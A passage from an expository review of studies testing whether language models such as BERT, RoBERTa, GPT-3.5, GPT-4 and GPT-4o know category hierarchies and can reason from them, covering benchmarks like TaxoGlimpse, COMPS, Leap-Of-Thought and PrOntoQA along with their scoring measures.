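The nouns came from a 1983 experiment in which Fischler and colleagues recorded people's brain responses to such sentences. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a response called the N400 about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and it is generally weaker when the word fits what came before. The N400 was weaker for "bird" than for "tree" after "A robin is a", and also after "A robin is not a", where "bird" makes the sentence false. People know that a robin is a bird, so the N400 seems to reflect how well two words go together, before the reader has worked out the whole sentence.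 Ettinger chose the items to test whether a language model would show the same insensitivity to "not".

In the affirmative sentences, both sizes of BERT had the right category among their five most likely words for all 18 nouns. The category was the most likely word for only 7 or 8 of them. In every other case, BERT repeated the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy", which is true but uninformative. Ettinger also compared the probabilities of the true and false endings, and BERT gave the true one a higher probability in every affirmative sentence but in none of the negative ones. For "A robin is not a ...", the larger model's top predictions were "robin" and "bird".

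So BERT had learned to associate "robin" with "bird", but the word "not" hardly affected its predictions. It did better on a few negative sentences that people might actually write, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ...", and the larger model preferred the true ending in all of them. Ettinger suspects that such statements are more frequent in the training text. That seems likely, since people rarely have a reason to write that a robin is not a tree, but a reader who understands "not" can complete such a sentence without having seen it before.

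BERT is long outdated, but the problem has also appeared in a newer model. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) mention in their survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* that Llama 2 70B, a much larger model from 2023, answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" This single example doesn't show how often the model made such mistakes.

Eighteen common nouns are also too few to show how much BERT knew. *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting* (Hanna and Mareček, 2021) used 863 words in 25 categories. The words came from experiments in which people had half a minute to list as many members of a category, such as fish, as they could. BERT named the right category for up to 57% of the words. This was an easy test, because words that people think of that quickly are familiar. Hanna and Mareček also tested uncommon words and concluded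 from the results that BERT's knowledge of categories was still limited.

BERT's accuracy also depended on the wording of the question. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which BERT's accuracy fell from 68% to 44% when the nouns were plural. If a model correctly classifies "a robin" as a bird but fails on "robins", it is hard to say whether it had stored the fact at all. Cao and colleagues also gave people and six language models the same word-relation task, and the people did significantly better on all six relations, including hypernyms.

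### "Lionel Messi is a ..."

The sentences about robins and daisies are about the subclass relation. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of membership in *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?* They took named individuals, including people and teams, from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and had models complete sentences such as "Lionel Messi is a ..." by ranking DBpedia's 783 classes. More than one answer could be right, since Messi is both a soccer player and a person.

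They tested several versions of BERT and the related model RoBERTa in this way, and asked the same kind of question about subclasses ("Person is a ..."). They added a multiple-choice version for GPT-3.5 because OpenAI released ChatGPT towards the end of the project. Each question had 20 options, and only the narrowest correct class counted as right. The numbers are percentages.

| | Individual to class | Class to wider class |
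|---|---|---|
| Guessing the most frequent classes, first choice right | 15.4 | 8.1 |
| Best BERT or RoBERTa model, first choice right | 24.8 | 37.9 |
| Best BERT or RoBERTa model, a right answer in the top five | 50.6 | 55.9 |
| BERT, 20 options | 42.6 | 52.4 |
| GPT-3.5, 20 options | 70.2 | 83.6 |

Both generations of models did worse with individuals than with classes. This is expected, because there are far more individuals than classes and most individuals have rare names. Some names, however, include the category, which makes the question easier. For example, a model can work out that "Argentina National Football Team" is a team without having heard of it. The scores therefore probably overstate the models' knowledge of individuals slightly.

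Wu and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model that has a category fact can use it. They replaced the name with a meaningless one, such as X, told the model that X is a person, and asked what else X is. To answer "animal", the model needs the fact that persons are animals. GPT-3.5 had already answered questions about such facts, so Wu and colleagues could sort the new questions by whether it knew the one it needed:

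- It had got the fact wrong earlier: 19.0% correct.
- It had got the fact right earlier: 91.9% correct.
- The prompt stated the fact: 97.4% correct.

The difference between the first two numbers suggests that GPT-3.5 nearly always used the facts it had, and that most of its mistakes came from missing facts. But the prompt had no distractor like the dax that Misra and colleagues put beside their wug, so GPT-3.5 may only have associated "person" with "animal". Wu and colleagues similarly caution that BERT may have improved when the prompt contained the answer only because of priming.

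### Ten taxonomies, from shopping to biology

The questions so far were mostly about familiar things. Sun, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?*, also asked about less familiar ones. Their benchmark, TaxoGlimpse, draws on ten taxonomies. Three are product catalogues (eBay, Amazon and Google), and one is Schema.org. The others cover computer science topics, geographical features, languages, diseases, adverse medical events and living things. The ten range from 595 categories at eBay to about 2.2 million in the biological taxonomy of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI).

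Most questions ask whether one category is a type of another, and the model can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Half of them name the true parent. The other half name a wrong one, which can be easy or hard to reject. Take *Felis*, the genus of the domestic cat, whose parent is the cat family:

- An easy wrong parent is any other family, picked at random, such as the rose family.
- A hard wrong parent is a sibling of the true one, such as the dog family, which belongs to the same order.

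A model that only detects whether two words are related can reject the roses but not the dogs. Sun and colleagues tested eighteen models. These are the results for the two best-known models, and for a small model, Flan-T5-3B, after fine-tuning on taxonomies, on the questions with hard wrong parents. All numbers are percentages, and guessing would give 50% correct.

| Taxonomy | GPT-4: correct | GPT-4: "I don't know" | Claude 3 Opus: correct | Claude 3 Opus: "I don't know" | Fine-tuned Flan-T5-3B: correct |
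|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay products | 92.1 | 0.3 | 90.1 | 3.3 | 90.4 |
| Google products | 85.7 | 1.1 | 78.1 | 9.0 | 86.0 |
| Diseases | 91.7 | 0.1 | 87.1 | 4.1 | 89.1 |
| Computer science | 70.8 | 1.7 | 62.4 | 11.1 | 75.3 |
| Living things | 65.3 | 13.2 | 44.9 | 45.6 | 72.5 |
| Languages | 62.6 | 15.4 | 24.4 | 71.4 | 71.1 |

Accuracy generally fell as subjects became more specialised. Diseases were an exception, perhaps because their taxonomy consists of the codes that American doctors and insurers use for billing, which are common on the web.

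On TaxoGlimpse's questions about languages, Claude 3 Opus answered 24.4% correctly and responded "I don't know" to 71.4%, which the benchmark counts as not correct. Of the questions it did answer, it got about 85% right, against 74% for GPT-4. It may have answered only the easier ones, so this doesn't prove that it has more knowledge of languages. Still, a model that responds "I don't know" when it lacks the knowledge is more useful than its ranking suggests, and Sun and colleagues call such caution desirable.

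In most of the taxonomies, accuracy also fell from the top levels to the bottom. GPT-4 correctly answered that Sinitic is a type of Sino-Tibetan language, but made mistakes lower down, including on whether Hailu is a type of Hakka Chinese. In the biological taxonomy, most models did little better than guessing on the middle levels but suddenly improved at the very bottom, where the question is which genus a species belongs to. They improved there because a species' name includes its genus. One can answer that *Verbascum chaixii* belongs to the genus *Verbascum* without knowing that it is a plant. In the taxonomy of adverse medical events, names near the bottom also resemble those of their parent categories, and accuracy rose there too.

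Asking the models to think step by step made little difference to the best ones. This makes sense if the problem is a missing fact, since a model can't work out by reasoning which branch of Chinese Hailu belongs to. Larger models were not always better. Fine-tuning on the subject helped much more, and the small Flan-T5 model beat GPT-4 on languages and living things.

Sun and colleagues also ran a test they call "instance typing", in which the instances include species, languages and diseases with a particular cause. Unlike the question about Messi, asking whether a species is a type of mammal tests the subclass relation. The products they used are more like the iPhone in YAGO 4.5, which could be either a class or an instance. As before, accuracy was lower for specialised subjects and, in most cases, for lower levels.

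They recommended keeping hand-made taxonomies for specialised fields and letting language models replace the lower levels of shopping catalogues. To test this, they removed the lowest level of Amazon's taxonomy, which held 59% of its categories, and had Llama 2 70B sort the products instead. The model found 79% of the products that belonged in a category, and 71% of the products it returned were correct. That is probably not accurate enough for a shop. Current models would surely do better, but nobody appears to have published TaxoGlimpse results for models from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

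### Answers that contradict each other

TaxoGlimpse scores every question separately. A different approach is to look at whether a model's answers fit together. In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) describe what happened when they asked a question-answering model, Macaw, three questions:

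- Is a sparrow a bird? Yes.
- Does a bird have feet? Yes.
- Does a sparrow have feet? No.

The first two answers are the premises of a property inheritance, and the third denies its conclusion, so even a reader who knows nothing about sparrows can see that something is wrong. Consistency tests are useful because they can reveal a mistake without an answer key. However, they can't show which of the three answers is wrong, and a model can be consistent while getting every answer wrong.

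To measure how often this happened, Mitchell and colleagues used a collection of facts about 85 things, mostly of the sort "a lion can drink liquids", together with 4,060 rules such as "if something is a bird, it has feet". A rule counts only if the model has answered "yes" to its first half. The consistency score is then the share of these rules that the model's answers obey:

consistency = 1 − (rules broken ÷ rules that apply)

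The smaller version of Macaw gave answers that broke 16.5% of the applicable rules, and the larger version gave answers that broke 12.9%. These rates mean little unless one also checks whether the answers are true, because a model that answers "no" to everything breaks no rules.

Mitchell and colleagues then tried to correct the answers without retraining Macaw. A second model estimated which answers implied or contradicted each other, and a program searched for the set of answers that best balanced these relations against Macaw's confidence in each answer. For example, if Macaw answered with high confidence that a sparrow is a bird and with low confidence that it has no feet, the program would change the answer about feet. The share of broken rules dropped to 8.0% for the smaller version and 5.3% for the larger one. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.83 to 0.91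 and from 0.86 to 0.93, respectively. So Macaw's other answers often contained the information needed to correct a wrong one.

The method works less well for rules with exceptions. If a program treated "birds fly" as a strict rule, it would replace a model's correct answer that penguins don't fly with a wrong one.

Cheng and colleagues retell the example with a magpie and its wings. They still describe Macaw, which dates from 2021, as state of the art, although it was not in 2025.

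### Getting the whole chain right

Another way to combine questions is to follow one thing all the way up its taxonomy. Is it a sparrow? A bird? A vertebrate? An animal? Hierarchical consistency is the share of chains on which a model gets every question right. For N chains, where chain i has Lᵢ questions:

HC = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ₁ × cᵢ₂ × ... × cᵢLᵢ)

Each c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single mistake makes the product 0. The name is slightly misleading, because the score measures whether the answers are right. A model that identified every sparrow as a trout and then classified the trout correctly would be consistent in the ordinary sense but would score 0.

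The measure is also much stricter than ordinary accuracy. If a model answers each of four questions correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole chain right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). With seven questions, it would be 48%. Real mistakes are rarely independent. On four-question chains, the model would get 90% of the chains right if its mistakes all fell on the same difficult chains, but only 60% if no two mistakes fell on the same chain. A low score can therefore come from a few mistakes spread over many chains, so interpreting it requires knowing the accuracy on single questions.

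Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, used this measure on models that can process images. They showed each model a picture and asked four-choice questions about it at every level of a taxonomy. The wrong options came from the same level and were the ones that a separate program found most similar to the picture. These are some of the results for 5,388 animal species, in percent:

| Model | Species right | Whole chain right |
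|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.3 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.2 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4o | 63.8 | 43.0 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 95.9 | 41.8 |

BioCLIP 2 is a specialised model that matches pictures of living things with their names. It almost always picked the right species, but it got at least one of the wider categories wrong for more than half of the pictures. If it had a taxonomy and used it, it would have inferred the wider categories from the species.

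Tan and colleagues then tested the language models inside some of these systems with text alone. The smaller open models scored between 11.6% and 54.2% on the animals, and Tan and colleagues conclude that such models lack the taxonomic knowledge and limit the whole system's performance. (The models' internal representations contained more of the hierarchy than their answers showed.) The conclusion is plausible for these models, but it can't fully explain the gap, because BioCLIP 2 has the same gap and is not built on a large language model.

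GPT-4o scored 96.9% on the same animals in text. This is the best available hint of how a stronger model would do on a test like TaxoGlimpse, where the older GPT-4 got only 65% of the questions about living things right. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Tan and colleagues tested species that people photograph and upload to the website iNaturalist, while TaxoGlimpse draws on the NCBI taxonomy, which includes over two million species, most of them obscure. But GPT-4o had clearly learned the taxonomy of reasonably well-known animals. It didn't always use that knowledge when classifying pictures, since it got the species right for 63.8% of them and the whole chain for only 43.0%.

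### What training on images changes

Developers often build a model that can process images by taking a finished language model and training it further on pictures and text together. This extra training could improve the model's knowledge of categories. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*. They compared seven text-only models with the image-trained models built from them, all with 7 to 11 billion parameters.

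In the main test, both models in a pair received only text. Qin and colleagues turned 1,342 scenes from an existing image dataset into written descriptions and asked yes-or-no questions about them. If a description mentioned a dog on a yellow surfboard, for example, they first asked whether there were any dogs, then replaced "dog" with its hypernyms, such as "canine", "mammal" and "animal". Each of these questions came with four others about things that weren't in the scene. A model got credit only if it answered all five correctly, and it counted as hierarchically consistent only if it did so at every level.

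The image-trained model did better in six of the seven pairs. The exception was Llava-1.5, which is based on the text-only model Vicuna. Without the description, most of the image-trained models did little better than guessing, so they had not just memorised the answers from the original dataset.

Training on images might have taught the models new facts about categories or helped them use the facts they already had. To distinguish between these explanations, Qin and colleagues asked about the same categories directly, with questions such as "Is it true that a cat is a feline?" and "Is it true that a cat is a vehicle?" In most pairs, the two models did about equally well, and both generally did well. Their internal representations of the category words also hardly differed. The title's claim, that training on images changes the use of this knowledge more than its content, rests mainly on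 the contrast between these findings and the earlier results.

Image training might help simply by giving a model practice in answering questions about scenes. Qin and colleagues partly address this possibility with another measure, which counts questions about wider categories only where the model had already answered the question about the dog itself correctly. In the Qwen2.5 pair, which they examined most closely, the image-trained model's advantage was particularly clear on this measure and on hierarchical consistency. So it was better specifically at inferring that the dog is a mammal.

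A flaw in the scoring is more worrying. For some kinds of question, such as whether there is a green boat when the boat is white, the right answer to the original question and all four additional ones is "no". Going by the published counts, a model that always answered "no" would get full credit for about 40% of the sets. The image-trained models weren't doing that, since they got at least 89% of the original questions about the descriptions right. But a stronger tendency to answer "no" could still explain part of their advantage, and it would not help on the direct questions, where every set includes a "yes".

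Visual similarity may explain why training on images helps with a task in text. Qin and colleagues found that the image-trained Qwen2.5 model did best on categories whose members look alike. Horses look like other equines, for example, while fish and mammals share few visible features that would mark both as vertebrates. The relation was weaker and not statistically significant for the text-only version. This is only a correlation, as they acknowledge, and all of these models are small and date from 2025 or earlier.

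### Partial credit for a near miss

Hierarchical consistency gives no credit to someone who takes a sparrow for a robin, or to someone who just answers "bird". Both answers are closer to the truth than "trout". Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, needed a score that reflects this, because models that describe pictures in their own words often give an answer such as "conifer" for a Norway spruce. They use three measures, which compare the path from the top of the taxonomy to the model's answer with the path to the right answer:

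- hierarchical precision (hP) = shared categories ÷ categories on the path to the model's answer
- hierarchical recall (hR) = shared categories ÷ categories on the path to the right answer
- hierarchical F-score (hF) = 2 · hP · hR ÷ (hP + hR)

Precision falls when an answer contains something false, and recall falls when it leaves out something true. For a house sparrow, the path has seven ranks: animals, chordates, birds, passerines (the order of perching birds), the sparrow family, the genus *Passer* and the species. An American robin is also a passerine but belongs to the thrush family, so the two paths share the first four ranks and differ in the last three. A sparrow labelled as a robin therefore gets:

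hP = 4/7, hR = 4/7, hF = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

Other answers for the same sparrow get these scores:

| Answer | hP | hR | hF |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sparrow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passerine | 1 | 4/7 | 0.73 |
| Bird | 1 | 3/7 | 0.60 |
| American robin | 4/7 | 4/7 | 0.57 |
| Trout | 2/7 | 2/7 | 0.29 |
| Animal | 1 | 1/7 | 0.25 |

"Bird" is true and "robin" is false, but their F-scores are almost the same. "Trout" scores higher than "animal", because a trout shares two ranks with a sparrow and the answer "animal" contains only one. Precision is a better measure for someone who only wants to avoid false labels, because it gives every true answer a 1. The scores also depend on how many ranks the taxonomy has. If everything in a test is a chordate, one might leave out the first two ranks, and the robin would then share two of five ranks and score 0.40.

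*Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-Box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* (Xie, Lesperance and Taylor, 2026) applied the F-score to threatened or nearly threatened arthropods, including insects and spiders. GPT-4o received another model's written description of each photograph, along with reference texts found by a search. It then classified the animal rank by rank and stopped at the first rank where it was unsure.

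| Rank | Animals for which GPT-4o gave an answer | Correct answers (%) | Average hF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 950 | 96.6 | 0.98 |
| Order | 922 | 87.2 | 0.96 |
| Family | 745 | 69.3 | 0.91 |
| Genus | 223 | 45.3 | 0.87 |
| Species | 55 | 45.5 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o named a species for only 55 of the 950 animals and was right for about 25 of them. Performance in TaxoGlimpse also declined towards the lowest levels, but probably for a different reason. TaxoGlimpse gives the model a category's name and asks for its parent. Here the model has to identify the animal from a description, which may not mention the details that separate two rare beetles. GPT-4o is also from 2024, and the study doesn't include any newer models.

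GPT-4o's average F-score for species is 0.85, although it named only 45.5% of the species correctly. Wrong names must therefore have scored about 0.72 on average, mostly from credit for higher ranks that GPT-4o had already identified correctly. The 45.5% accuracy is more relevant to a conservationist who needs to know whether a beetle belongs to an endangered species.

Stopping when unsure helps only if likely errors can be identified. Xie and colleagues trained a small program to predict whether GPT-4o's answers were right, using its prompts and answers. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, the program rated the right one higher in 75% to 80% of cases, compared with 57% for a score based on GPT-4o's own word probabilities. But most of those answers were about the upper ranks. When every rank counted equally, the program no longer consistently beat the probability score, and it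 did worst at the lower ranks, where GPT-4o made most of its mistakes.

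## Testing inference from statements given in the prompt

Researchers can also put some or all of the premises in the prompt, so that recall alone is not enough. The main tests of this kind differ in which facts the model must still recall.

### A wug, a robin and a distractor

Misra and colleagues built COMPS in three stages, each of which blocks another shortcut. They started from a list of properties that 123 people had written down for 638 everyday things. People leave out obvious properties, and they had mentioned breathing for only 6 of the 152 animals. An answer key based on this list would mark a model wrong for saying that the other 146 breathe, so Misra and colleagues used a version they had extended by hand, with 521 concepts and 3,645 properties.

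The first stage has 49,280 minimal pairs about known things, such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". Each thing that has a property is paired with up to four that lack it: the nearest one in WordNet, the one that shares the most properties, the one whose name occurs in the most similar contexts, and one chosen at random. For the zebra, which has stripes, these were a horse, a deer, a giraffe and a bat.

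The study tested 22 models, none with more than 6 billion parameters. They did well when the alternatives were random but scored up to 25 points lower when the alternatives were similar. GPT-J, the largest, chose correctly in all four comparisons only 53% of the time, though guessing would do so 6.25% of the time.

The second and third stages use only the animals, with about 13,800 pairs each. The second introduces an invented animal, the wug, and the third adds the dax as a distractor, either before the wug or between the wug and the question. These are the averages for all 22 models, where guessing gives 50%:

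| Stage | Sentence the model should prefer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known things | A robin can fly. | 68.4 |
| Known animals only | A robin can fly. | 67.1 |
| Wug | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9 |
| Distractor first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 59.2 |
| Distractor next to the question | The same, with the first two sentences swapped | 47.2 |

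The models scored slightly higher on the wug stage than on the first stage, which is suspicious because the wug stage looks harder. A model that wrongly prefers "a penguin can fly" should also prefer a flying wug when the wug is a penguin. But when models got the pair about known animals wrong, they still got the matching wug pair right 41.3% of the time, so they can't have inferred those answers from what they had stored about the animals.

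When the distractor was next to the question, the average score was 47.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, but results differed greatly between kinds of model. The distractor's position had no systematic effect on models like BERT, which use the words on both sides of a gap. Models that read from left to right did much worse when the distractor came last, and the larger ones did worst. GPT-J scored about 24%, or 26.2 points below chance, on animals it had classified correctly in the first stage.

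Random guessing would score 50%, so chance doesn't explain a score of 24%. Most likely, these models attached the property to whichever invented animal the prompt mentioned last. GPT-J's log-probabilities for "has hooves" in one set of sentences show this pattern. A value closer to zero means a higher probability.

| Context | Right animal | Wrong animal |
|---|---|---|
| A horse / a dog | −3.83 | −4.96 |
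| A fep is a horse / a dog. Therefore, a fep | −2.15 | −3.39 |
| A wug is a dog. A fep is a horse. Therefore, a fep / a wug | −2.92 | −2.90 |
| A fep is a horse. A wug is a dog. Therefore, a fep / a wug | −3.62 | −3.09 |

GPT-J had stored the fact about horses and could apply it to a fep, but when the prompt also mentioned a wug, it could no longer identify which of the two was the horse. A preference for the last animal mentioned also raises the score when the distractor comes first, so the 59.2% in the earlier table probably overstates the model's ability. The average for the two orders is 53.2%, barely better than guessing.

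Misra and colleagues also tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on a sample of 1,200 pairs per stage. The GPT-3.5 models got about 91% of the wug pairs right, but they too fell below chance when the distractor was next to the question. The overall pattern was the same with a different set of nonsense words and with the wording "a wug is a type of robin". Misra and colleagues didn't test people, and they leave open whether people would always ignore the distractor.

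### Later runs of COMPS

The original test may have been unfair because it gave models no instructions or examples. A person who read "A wug is a beaver. A dax is a gorilla. Therefore, a dax..." without context might also wonder what the point was. In *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) therefore put up to six solved examples in the prompt, with and without instructions. They tested twelve models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

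Examples create a new shortcut, because a model can learn to choose the first animal if the right one comes first in all six examples. The researchers therefore tested each model on problems with the same order as the examples and on problems with the opposite order. They also used different animals, properties and nonsense words in the test than in the examples.

Without examples, the models performed near chance on average, and instructions alone didn't help. With more examples, they improved steadily until they did about as well with invented animals as with real ones. A small change to the task undid much of this improvement. The new version used the question "Which one of them has a flat tail?" and compared the probabilities of "wug" and "dax" as answers. GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B mostly answered according to the animals' position in the examples, and some fell below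 chance when the test reversed the order.

Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B stayed well above chance on both versions, as did all four models further trained to follow instructions. One of those four, OLMo-7B-Instruct, still favoured the animal mentioned first after six examples in which the second was correct.

Researchers now use COMPS mainly to test small models trained on little text. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) uses it, as does *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of models trained on the language that individual children hear. *XCOMPS* (2025) is a multilingual version. Nobody appears to have published COMPS results for the frontier models of 2026. Many of those models don't provide the word probabilities that the original scoring needs, but anyone could give them the "which one of them" version as a written question, and they would probably rarely get it wrong.

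### Whales, mammals and belly buttons

COMPS gives the model the category link and requires it to recall the property. *Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020) does the reverse. Its prompt might state that mammals have belly buttons and ask whether a whale has one, so the model has to recall that whales are mammals.

They generated such problems from WordNet and ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. Each full prompt contained six statements in random order, two of them necessary and four of them distractors:

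- Mammals have belly buttons (necessary).
- A whale is a mammal (necessary).
- Fish do not have belly buttons.
- A whale is not a fish.
- Some other fact about whales.
- Some other fact about belly buttons.

Because of the sentence about fish, a model can't simply answer "yes" whenever the prompt mentions belly buttons. In problems whose right answer is "no", the animal is a salmon, and the model needs the sentence about fish instead.

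Talmor and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT, on 30,906 of these problems and tested it on 1,289 about other things. They left out the category links in half of the training problems. Without that step, RoBERTa learned to answer "false" whenever a link was missing. This is the wrong policy for a model that is supposed to use its own knowledge, though it would have been right for RuleTaker, an earlier dataset of facts and rules in plain English, where anything that doesn't follow from the prompt counts as false.

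These are RoBERTa's scores in percent. The last column covers problems about parts, such as inferring that a hand has atoms because it has cells and cells have atoms. RoBERTa had no training on such problems.

| What the prompt contained | Categories | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 65.2 | 70.8 |
| All premises | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| All premises except the links | 88.8 | 86.9 |

RoBERTa could answer some questions from memory and nearly all when it had both premises. When the category link was left out, its score dropped about 11 points. To find out why, Talmor and colleagues asked RoBERTa separately about the missing links, such as whether a whale is a mammal and whether it is a fish, and sorted the problems by its answers. They also repeated the test with meaningless properties, such as being a "group-1", so that RoBERTa could not answer from memory.

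| RoBERTa's beliefs about the missing links | Real properties (%) | Meaningless properties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 99.7 | 95.0 |
| Some wrong | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| All wrong | 13.0 | 7.1 |

When RoBERTa's stored links were correct, it did as well as when the prompt stated them. When they were wrong, it got only 13% of the problems right, whereas guessing would have got about half right. This is as expected from a model that reasons consistently from false premises. For example, a model that classes whales as fish and reads that fish have no belly buttons will infer that a whale has none, which is a valid inference from a false premise.

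This also means a user can correct the model without fine-tuning it on the missing fact. When Talmor and colleagues added the right links to the prompt wherever RoBERTa had them wrong, its accuracy rose from 88.8% to 98.3%. Wu and colleagues later found a similar dependence on stored facts in GPT-3.5, but their prompts had no distractors.

However, RoBERTa had been trained on tens of thousands of examples of this exact kind of inference. To test whether this was necessary, Talmor and colleagues trained another copy on two separate skills: answering factual yes-or-no questions from memory, and reasoning from stated premises in RuleTaker. Its training included no problems that combined the two. Its accuracy still rose from 65.4% when given only the question to 79.1% when also given the property rules, so it could combine the skills to some extent without direct training.

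An older kind of network, whose only pre-training was in its word vectors, improved from 61.3% to 76.1% after training on the same problems. Those vectors mostly record which words occur in similar contexts. Part of RoBERTa's gain may likewise require only that "whale" is more closely associated with "mammal" than with "fish".

### PrOntoQA: a fictional taxonomy with a proof

Both tests rely on real animals, so the model's knowledge always plays some part. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, wanted to measure the inference alone. Their program, PrOntoQA, invents the taxonomy too, and puts all of it in the prompt. It generates a problem as follows:

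1. It creates a chain of 3 to 10 categories, each a subclass of the next. A category may also have a property.
2. It picks a category at random and makes a named individual a member of it.
3. It walks up the chain for a set number of steps and stops at a category or a property. The path it has taken is the proof.
4. It turns the chain into English sentences and adds a distractor.
5. It asks whether the conclusion is true, or whether its negation is.

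The fictional version uses category names like "wumpus" and "zumpus", but Saparov and He illustrate the format with real categories. The prompt states that each cat is a carnivore, that no carnivore is herbivorous and that carnivores are mammals, along with several other facts about mammals, vertebrates and animals. It also states that Fae is a cat. The model must then determine whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous.

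| Line | Statement | In logic | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fae is a cat | cat(fae) | given |
| 2 | Every cat is a carnivore | ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)) | given |
| 3 | Fae is a carnivore | carnivore(fae) | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | No carnivore is herbivorous | ∀x (carnivore(x) → ¬herbivorous(x)) | given |
| 5 | Fae is not herbivorous | ¬herbivorous(fae) | lines 3 and 4 |

The symbol ¬ means "not". The prompt also states that carnivores are mammals, so after line 3, "Fae is a mammal" would also be a valid next line, but it leads away from the goal. Saparov and He call such a step misleading.

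PrOntoQA adds a distractor, a statement that gives an unrelated category the opposite property. For Fae, this could be "every insect is herbivorous." Without this distractor, "herbivorous" would occur in only one of the given facts, and a model could copy the answer from that sentence without using any facts about Fae. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, answered almost perfectly when there were no distractors.

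A model can also guess "true" or "false" correctly half the time. So Saparov and He put eight solved problems in each prompt to get the model to write out its proof. A program then translated every line back into logic and checked whether it followed from earlier lines, whether it skipped a step, and whether it led towards the goal. (This simple structure has since made PrOntoQA useful for tracing circuits inside models.)

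### True, false and fictional categories

Saparov and He ran 400 problems in each of 48 conditions. Of the GPT-3 models they tried, only the largest version of InstructGPT did better than chance. It handled proofs of one and three steps well. With five steps and fictional categories, its accuracy depended on the order of the sentences. When the sentences went from the top of the taxonomy down, opposite to the order of the proof, only 54.5% of its proofs were correct.

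They also compared fictional taxonomies with true ones and with false ones, in which, for example, all mammals are cats. InstructGPT did much better on the true taxonomies, where it did no worse with five steps than with three. It already knew that cats are mammals, for instance, so it could skip steps. A good score on true taxonomies is therefore weak evidence of inference. On the false taxonomies, which contradicted its prior knowledge, it surprisingly did only slightly worse than on the fictional ones.

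Prior belief does more harm when a model has to judge whether an argument is valid. Consider two syllogisms, arguments that relate two categories by way of a third term:

- All mammals breathe. All cats breathe. Therefore, all cats are mammals.
- All mammals live on land. All whales are mammals. Therefore, all whales live on land.

The first conclusion is true but doesn't follow from its premises, as replacing cats with birds shows, while the second is false but does follow. People tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones, which psychologists call a content effect. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found strong content effects on syllogisms in both people and models. On easier inferences, people and models were both accurate and content mattered little, so beliefs seem to affect answers mainly when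 the logic is hard.

Small models still show the content effect. A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11, asked teams to build systems that judge syllogisms by their form, and scored them on both accuracy and content effect. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains that an effect of zero means believability does not influence a system's answers. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), Qwen 3 4B was weak on syllogisms and showed a high content effect, but was useful for translating them into formulas for a theorem prover. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reduced the effect substantially by replacing the content with abstract structure, which is the same idea as calling a cat a wumpus.

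The UFAL-CUNI team also warns that the competition's main score is very sensitive. With so few test items, it can heavily penalise a system that is accurate and hardly affected by content.

### Choosing the next step

In five-step problems with fictional categories, about 93% of InstructGPT's individual steps followed strictly from earlier lines and about 6% were invalid. In the proofs that failed, the first mistake was usually a valid step that did not lead toward the conclusion.

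In one failed proof, InstructGPT had to determine whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. It correctly moved up the taxonomy from zumpus to tumpus, wumpus, impus and dumpus. The prompt stated that no dumpus is hot, so one more step would have finished the proof. InstructGPT instead used the sentence "Dumpuses are vumpuses" and continued up to numpus, the top of the chain. It then invented a link from numpuses to jompuses, which took it back to the bottom of the taxonomy and from there to zumpus again. It concluded that Alex is feisty and answered "True".

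InstructGPT sometimes returned to the correct proof after a misleading step, but this became less likely the longer it had strayed. Saparov and He tried two remedies on 100 problems. They first sampled 40 proofs per problem and chose the answer with the highest total probability, which gave 56% correct proofs. They also showed the model examples of a search that reaches dead ends and backtracks, which gave 55%. Neither result differs meaningfully from the original 54.5%.

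Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit Planning Helps Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, had more success by moving the search into a separate program. Before committing to a step, the program has language models continue for several steps from each candidate, and a verification model estimates which continuation comes closest to proving the goal. With GPT-3.5, this did significantly better on PrOntoQA than a chain of thought. Because the program searches for convincing proofs, it sometimes finds one for a false statement, so Zhao and colleagues trained the verification model to give such proofs lower scores.

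### Inferring a fact that the prompt leaves out

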